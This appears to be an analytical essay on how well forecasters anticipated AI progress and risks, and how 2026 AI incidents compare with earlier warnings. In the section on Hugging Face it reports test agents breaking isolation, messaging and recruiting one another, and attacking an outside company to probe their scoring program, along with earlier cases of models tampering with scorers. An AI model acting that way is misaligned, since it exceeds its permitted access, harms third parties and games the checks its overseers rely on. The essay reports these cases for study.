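The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts about future events and later checks their answers. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

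| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Any one of these misses could be bad luck, since events with a 21% chance happen about one time in five. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although they were not independent, because the same progress in language models contributed to all of them. The participants were not cautious about all technology, since they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they did.

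Forecasters had made the same error in an earlier series of contests, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated results on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The researchers' improvement suggests that people can learn from this kind of mistake when they see the results quickly.

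More recent forecasts suggest that many experts haven't learned this lesson. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, nearly five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

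A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The earlier leading models had solved one each, three in total. The expert forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so the forecasters missed by about three. By the usual statistical formula, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was clearly too low for the question as the institute had written it, but 15 problems are too few to show how badly the experts had misjudged the models' general ability.

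The panel's medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. Experts have often underestimated the pace of progress, but that doesn't show the company heads are right, because their forecasts could be much too high even if the experts' are too low.

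In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than its typical member's. A developer could therefore estimate when it will need a safeguard from both the trend and a group median, and have the safeguard ready before the earlier of the two dates.

### Novices fell short of the forecasts

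The laboratory trial with 153 novices is the best test so far of forecasts about practical ability, and the forecasts were too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. The median superforecaster expected 8% of the internet group and 16% of the AI group to do so, and the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

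Oddly, the people who knew the work best were the furthest off. Perhaps experienced virologists have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference, raising the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. By that measure, the virologists misjudged the novices more than they misjudged AI. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the differences between them.

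Forecasters had recently made the opposite mistake about a virology test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Within about a year, forecasters in the same field had underestimated how well a model could answer questions and overestimated what a novice could do with the answers. Adjusting all their forecasts to assume faster AI progress would have made the laboratory forecasts worse.

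After learning the trial's results, Parry's forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030, well below their median of 27% for 2025. They may have overcorrected, because some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. Repeating the trial would show fairly soon whether they had, which is an advantage of forecasts about practical ability over forecasts about harm.

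### The chance of an epidemic

Williams and colleagues also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents gave a baseline estimate, then revised it assuming AI had reached certain capabilities.

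| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years on average, and at 1.5% about once in 67. In the influenza scenario, the experts thought the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The measures on models included keeping the most advanced ones proprietary, so that nobody could download them and strip out the protections. The experts' estimate depends on safeguards working, but most of the novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested had little trouble getting sensitive information out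 of protected models.

The middle rows are strange because, taken literally, they mean that a high score on a written test is more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make live influenza. The gap is small and may be noise. The experts may also have treated the test score as a sign that AI had many other abilities. Either way, the decimal places are not reliable.

A bigger puzzle is what to do with the 1.5%, because AI had already met the condition attached to it. Imagine a single forecaster who holds both median views. Her baseline of 0.3% has to be an average over futures in which AI has the capability by early 2026, the date that the question specified, and futures in which it doesn't. Even if she saw no risk at all in the futures without it, she could have given the capability at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. On learning that AI already had it, she should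 have raised her estimate fivefold. (Medians from a group need not fit together as neatly as one person's views, so this is only a rough check.)

Forecasters in general don't seem to have made that jump. When Parry and colleagues ran their survey some months later, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because they asked different people about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than the earlier group had assumed, and the laboratory trial gave them some reason to.

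After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median would rise to 0.7%. These forecasters revise their estimates in a sensible direction when they see new evidence, but it is much harder to find out whether their original estimates were accurate.

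### Why ten quiet years would prove little

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, and both expect it to stay constant. The first forecaster would then give a 97% chance (0.997¹⁰) of ten years without such an epidemic, and the second would give an 86% chance (0.985¹⁰). Ten years without one would therefore not discredit either forecast.

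| Years without such an epidemic | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Chance if the yearly risk is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% |

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should favour the lower estimate by 53 to 47 after the ten years without an epidemic. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 250 such years. At least one epidemic within the ten years would be much stronger evidence, and the same person should then favour the higher estimate by about 83 to 17, but more than 100,000 people would already have died.

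In practice the problem is worse. The risk that the forecasters disagree about will change over a decade as AI and the defences against it change. Investigators may also fail to establish how an outbreak began, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Even if investigators proved that a release was deliberate, they might never learn how much a chatbot had contributed.

Ordinary scoring doesn't solve this. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule will score very well until the year an important unlikely event does happen. Nor can we adopt the views on catastrophe of the people with the best short-term record. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their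 estimates of long-term risk, so the accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future much as everyone else did.

### Dates and rankings

Forecasts are most useful for deciding when to respond to a threat that has already been identified. Forecasts of test scores and laboratory trials can be checked within a year or two, soon enough for forecasters to learn from the results and for governments to see which forecasters to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who gets them right. For biological risk, it would make sense to include questions about intermediate steps, such as whether AI will double novices' success in the next trial, or how many dangerous test orders DNA companies will fail to stop. Repeated bad results on these measures would give warning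 before an epidemic.

Forecasts can also help to rank named threats and the defences against them, but the rankings deserve less trust than forecast dates. Ord ranked engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament considered biological risk less likely than either nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The institute had collected some of the biological estimates in a separate survey because it worried that an open debate might give attackers ideas. Forecasters therefore had less chance to test each other's reasoning on the danger that many AI leaders say they fear most. Rankings of safeguards may be more reliable, because an expert who is wrong by a factor of five about the chance of an epidemic could still be right that screening DNA orders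 would prevent a large share of epidemics.

Forecasting has little to offer for unnamed threats, because someone must first write a question that describes the event clearly enough for others to agree later on whether it happened. Inventing disasters, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, could supply more questions, but each disaster would become a named threat once someone wrote it down. The institute could instead ask a very broad question, such as the chance that AI will contribute to a million deaths by 2040, whatever the route. The forecast would include dangers that nobody has imagined and might persuade a finance ministry to spend more on general defences. But it wouldn't show where to look, and a decade in which nothing happened would be almost no evidence of whether it was accurate.

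## How the incidents of 2026 compare with earlier warnings

No AI incident in 2026 came close to catastrophe, so the year's events can't show whether any forecast of catastrophe is right. But several were serious enough to compare with earlier warnings. Where a warning missed something, it is usually clear whether that was the kind of harm, the route, the people responsible or the date.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

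In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating through the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the incident public on 18 September.

The Indian Express, retelling CNN's account, traces the error to an analyst at US Special Operations Command. The analyst gave a chatbot information from the ship's cargo manifest, other public material, and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications). The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report, and sent the report out.

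Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when more experienced analysts checked the information behind the report and found the mistake. The military then called off the boarding. CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

This account comes from four unnamed people. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch, which supplied the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes a former official who told CNN that the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so the chatbot's origin may not matter much. The account is detailed and plausible,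 but it rests on a single news report. Later articles, including Biddle's, add commentary but no independent confirmation.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst's report was in the standard format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Before chatbots, a trained person had probably spent some time with the evidence behind such a report, if only because writing it took time. A chatbot can produce the same kind of report without that work, and without a reliable measure of confidence, which intelligence analysts are supposed to state.

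The check that worked resembles the one at NORAD in 1979, when officers went back to the raw sensor data, but this one came very late. The analyst or a colleague could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the report went out. Ynet reports that American agencies have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before they act on it.

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and the chatbot probably did make this old kind of error quicker to commit.

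### Earlier warnings about chatbots in intelligence work

The closest earlier warning was a rule in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited American security agencies from circulating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless it carried a warning that readers would recognise. The drafters had evidently considered that an officer might mistake a machine's conclusion for an analyst's.

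The ship report may not have broken this rule. The chatbot had worked from real intelligence, so a lawyer could argue that the report was not based *solely* on AI. But officials seem to have discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report had no prominent warning. A better rule would have covered any report whose main conclusion came from a chatbot, however much real intelligence the analyst had given the chatbot.

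The framework's rules for "high-impact" uses of AI fit the case better. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for an action that could create significant risks to national security, which surely includes boarding a Chinese ship. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start testing such systems in realistic conditions, training the people who used them, and guarding against automation bias, which the framework mentions by name. Officials could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time. If the agencies had met them, the analyst should have known that a chatbot can make up details such as a ship's cargo.

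President Trump rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026, in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). CNN dates the ship incident only to the spring, so the framework was probably still in force at the time, and its removal probably didn't cause the incident. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for reliable systems, training on the limitations of AI, and a replacement policy within 90 days.

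Journalists had also raised the problem. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argued in March that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction, and that the dispute over autonomous weapons was hiding this deeper danger. It cited research from the Wharton business school that found people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that language models may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that help them spot rare exceptions. Such exceptions would include a ship that really is smuggling nuclear components and a report of smuggling that is false in an unfamiliar way.

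This was a good warning, but it would not have shown anyone where to look. It described a general decline in judgement, whereas the ship incident involved one analyst, one chatbot and a missing check. It also came out only weeks before the incident, or perhaps at about the same time.

Special Operations Command's leaders were cautious, though mainly about a different use of AI. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that the head of the command, Admiral Frank Bradley, told a conference in Florida that troops had to be "very careful" about AI in "the delivery of lethality". The command's top acquisition official, by contrast, spoke of AI reducing the mental effort of "mundane tasks". Reading a manifest and formatting a report both sound mundane, so someone who divided military AI into dangerous weapons and harmless paperwork would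 have considered the analyst's chatbot harmless.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported at least 168 deaths, a figure that had not been verified when The National published *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) in March. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children were killed. President Trump suggested another country was responsible, but The Decoder reported that American investigators thought US forces probably were.

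Investigators reportedly found a problem with old databases, although the strike is often described as an AI failure and may have been one. The US had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

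AI was certainly involved in the wider campaign. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Nobody has shown publicly that the school was one of them. If it was, Claude may have repeated an error in the database, and a human planner using the same database could have repeated it too.

AI could also have contributed without choosing the school, by speeding up the rest of the targeting process. Spending one person-hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people a full eight-hour shift. If a military generates targets faster than it can check them, it has to add checkers, wait, or check less. The US military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for confirming that the intelligence about a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

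More AI might have saved the school. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, some targeting experts said software could automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, was less interested in technical explanations and said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

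The closest earlier warning for Minab came seven years before the strike, when an analyst flagged the same building. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised the target database in 2020. An earlier precedent was the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. Planners had used a faulty method to locate their intended target, and the databases they consulted still placed the embassy at its old address.

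*Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language summary of CNN's coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes a more troubling failure, in which American commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. This conflicts with the account of a note that never reached them, unless the two stories concern different warnings. Connecting the databases would help with a lost note but would not stop commanders from ignoring a warning they had received.

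The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing what it knows. In March, 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had played in selecting targets, and in July lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### The senators' letter and the GAO's audit

After CNN's story about the ship, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of both cases by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. They also wanted the inspectors to look for other, undisclosed AI targeting failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter at length. The letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't confirm either case. It describes an AI platform "relying on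 outdated geospatial data" at Minab, which goes further than The Decoder's account.

The senators want standards strict enough to keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence reports. No organisation can achieve that, and human analysts have never kept their own reports free of errors either. The senators could more practically ask agencies to measure how often AI-assisted reports are wrong, compare this with the rate for ordinary reports, and require extra checks before anyone uses either kind to justify force.

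The GAO provided less dramatic but better documented evidence on 14 October. It surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one AI project at the Pentagon, such as a tool for identifying targets or processing surveillance. Its findings, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes them, included the following:

- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations.
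- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.
- The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division that helps to teach these principles, but had filled only three by February 2026, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

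Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The audit covered tools the Pentagon was building, while the analyst in the ship case may have been using an ordinary commercial chatbot.

The staffing figures don't depend on a sample, though, and a failure of imagination doesn't easily explain them. The Pentagon wrote the principles, created an office to promote them and then left most of its positions unfilled. "Neglect" may even understate the fault, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had considered the danger and decided to accept it. In a January speech, he argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations on staffing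 and oversight, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

### Trained scientists and unskilled criminals

In the most familiar warning about AI and biology, the dangerous person is a novice. The biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 report on the misuse of its models instead involved trained scientists, and it was often unclear whether they meant any harm.

Doubt about intent is unavoidable because a scientist studying why a virus spreads easily may be trying to prevent an epidemic or to start one, and would ask mostly the same questions either way. The great majority of scientists who ask them are presumably doing their jobs. So these cases aren't a count of attempted attacks or evidence that AI helped anyone build a weapon.

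The incidents are only weak evidence that the warnings named the wrong people, because companies can report only the misuse they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices and ten scientists ask a chatbot for worrying help. The company notices half of the scientists because their questions are precise, but only 2% of the novices because their questions are vague. Its report would then describe five scientists and two novices, although novices were ten times as common. The bias could also run the other way if novices are clumsy and easy to catch. Companies also can't see what people do with models running on their own computers.

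Anthropic's cases fit better with the suggestion that users with some training gain more from AI than complete beginners do. A company that monitors only for questions that show ignorance will miss the users most able to act on the answers.

Unskilled attackers have appeared in cybercrime instead. In 2024 a Japanese court convicted a 25-year-old with no background in computing who had used chatbots to create a malicious program. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. The bank hacks that Kantrowitz described in autumn 2026 were more ambitious, although neither of his examples proves that the attackers lacked skill.

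It makes sense that the novice appeared here first, because a chatbot's advice and the software an attacker needs are both text. A would-be criminal can run a program, see within seconds that it fails, show the error to the chatbot and try again, at almost no cost. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out that an experiment has failed, and then has to buy more materials. The novice trials found a similar gap between work on a screen and work at the bench.

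In 2018, Brundage and colleagues foresaw that unskilled people would use AI to carry out attacks. Most of the Black Hat attendees they cited expected attackers to use AI within a year, but clear public cases of unskilled people doing so took several more years to appear.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until four days later.

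METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote and did, but a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why it acts.

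If METR is right, the agents had no wish to hurt anyone, which partly supports Biddle's comparison with a guided missile that veers off course. But the agents also exchanged messages and recruited one another, which missiles don't do. People who worry about misaligned AI have never assumed that it must be malicious to be dangerous. Agents that break into another company to find out how a scoring program works are a small, real version of Bostrom's paper clip example.

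OpenAI had foreseen part of this. In September 2024 it had reported that one of its o1 models, during a malfunctioning hacking test, got the answer by using a part of the testing system it was not meant to access. OpenAI presented this as a minor example of a model acquiring more access than expected in pursuit of its goal. In 2025 METR reported that several leading models had tampered with the programs that scored them. Models were therefore already known to pursue goals in ways their developers had not intended. The surprising parts were the number of agents, their cooperation, and a victim outside the company.

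SB 53's rules on internal use show that California's lawmakers had already recognised that a model can be dangerous before its public release. That makes it less surprising that these agents caused harm during a test, even though most company safety frameworks concentrate on the decision to release a model.

The incident is awkward for people who rely on testing in advance, because an OpenAI test meant to measure a dangerous ability led to its use against a real company. Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Developers will have to keep running such tests, because otherwise they would release models without knowing what the models can do, but they need to contain a test of hacking ability about as carefully as a laboratory contains a virus.

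### Scoring the warnings

The table compares each case with earlier warnings. "Yes" means somebody had described that feature specifically enough for others to act on it, and "partly" means the description was too general or got something important wrong. The last column applies a stricter test, which is whether the case falls under one of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Regulators published the Code in July 2025, before all of these events except the earliest cybercrimes.

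| Case | Kind of harm | Route | Actor | Timing | In the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Yes | Partly | Yes | No date given | No |
| Minab school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No date given | No |
| Biological cases disclosed by Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Partly | Can't be scored | Yes |
| Cybercrime by the unskilled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected too soon | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | Partly | No date given | Yes |

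Some of these entries are debatable. The ship is marked only "partly" for its route because the 2024 framework covered reports based solely on AI, and this report combined AI with real intelligence. Minab gets the highest score for a warning about a building and a database, which would have been equally valid if AI had played no part in the strike. The biological cases can't be scored for timing because no attack is known to have taken place.

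None of the five cases was an unknown unknown. This is only mild evidence against the strong claim that the worst harm will come from a danger nobody has named, because we can infer little about the worst harm from five moderate incidents. The cases give more support to the weaker claim that people are watching the wrong danger. Both military cases fall outside the EU's list, and the ship is the only one of the five that might have led to a war between nuclear powers. The Code was never meant to cover military use, but AI developers and the press have focused on much the same risks as the Code.

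Supporters of threat modelling can point to the yeses in the "kind of harm" column, but they have more trouble explaining why so many accurate warnings prevented so little. In the Minab and ship cases, nobody took the step that had to follow the warning, which was to connect two databases or train an analyst. Posts at the Pentagon were empty, and more detailed threat models would not have filled them.

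The defences that worked were fairly general. Experienced analysts went back to the source material, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder, without either needing to have predicted the exact cause. But in both cases somebody had time to react, which the children in Minab did not.

### Hindsight and missing cases

The table makes the warnings look more accurate than they were, because anyone who already knows what happened can find a sentence that seems to predict it. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked how likely each ending had been. People rated an ending as more likely if they had been told it was the real one, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

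The rule about AI-written intelligence was one of nine prohibitions in the 2024 framework. Others covered matters such as detecting people's emotions and deciding immigration cases. An official reading the list in 2024 had no particular reason to think that this rule would matter most. Another prohibition, on removing human control from decisions about using nuclear weapons, would have looked far more important. In the ship case, people kept control throughout but still prepared to board.

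The EU Code is a fairer test because nobody could adjust it afterwards. It covered three of the five cases, but that figure depends on the choice of cases, and these five were not a random sample. Nobody could have hidden what happened at the school in Minab. The public knows about the ship because four people talked to CNN, about Hugging Face because the victim disclosed it, and about the biological cases because Anthropic chose to publish them. A company has some reason to disclose misuse it caught, because doing so makes its monitoring look good, but much less reason to look for misuse it missed.

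Selection could also hide surprises. People record an incident as an AI incident only if they realise that AI was involved. Investigators know to ask about the chatbot when the harm is familiar, but they might mistake a new kind of harm for a run of bad luck or ordinary human error. The table therefore lacks unknown unknowns partly because of how people build such tables.

One of CNN's sources said that false outputs like the one about the ship had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If so, the most informative facts about military AI are classified. The public has one near miss to study and can't tell whether it was the worst of many or the only one that went so far.

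### How close the ship came to war

The importance of a near miss depends on what would have happened next, which we can only guess. The error could have caused a nuclear war only if the boarding had gone ahead, people had started shooting, China had responded with force rather than a protest, and the two governments had kept escalating.

Earlier crises between the two countries suggest that most of these steps are far from automatic. The *Yinhe* affair and the bombing of the Belgrade embassy both ended in angry diplomatic protests, even though the bombing killed Chinese citizens. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing its pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days, then released them. None of these cases is an exact match, because the *Yinhe* inspection took place by agreement, whereas in 2026 armed Americans were about to board a Chinese ship during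 a war. China's armed forces are also much stronger now than in 2001.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed boarding had a 10% chance of leading to deadly fighting, that such fighting had a 10% chance of growing into a large war, and that a large war had a 10% chance of becoming nuclear. The boarding would then have carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war, an appalling risk to run because an analyst didn't check a manifest. Even so, it would be an exaggeration on these figures to say that the boarding "almost started a war". If militaries made 20 such mistakes and caught none of them, the total chance of nuclear war would be about 2%.

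The other unknown is how many false reports the safeguards would catch. Somebody did find the mistake about the ship, but one success in one known attempt would be unsurprising even if the safeguards failed half the time. The inspectors general could learn much more by counting the false AI-assisted reports that agencies have circulated and recording whether each was stopped by the analyst, by a reviewer, by the officers planning an operation, or only after the operation had begun. If analysts stopped nearly all of them, the ship incident was a rare exception. If many reached the planners, the next one may not be caught before the aircraft arrive.
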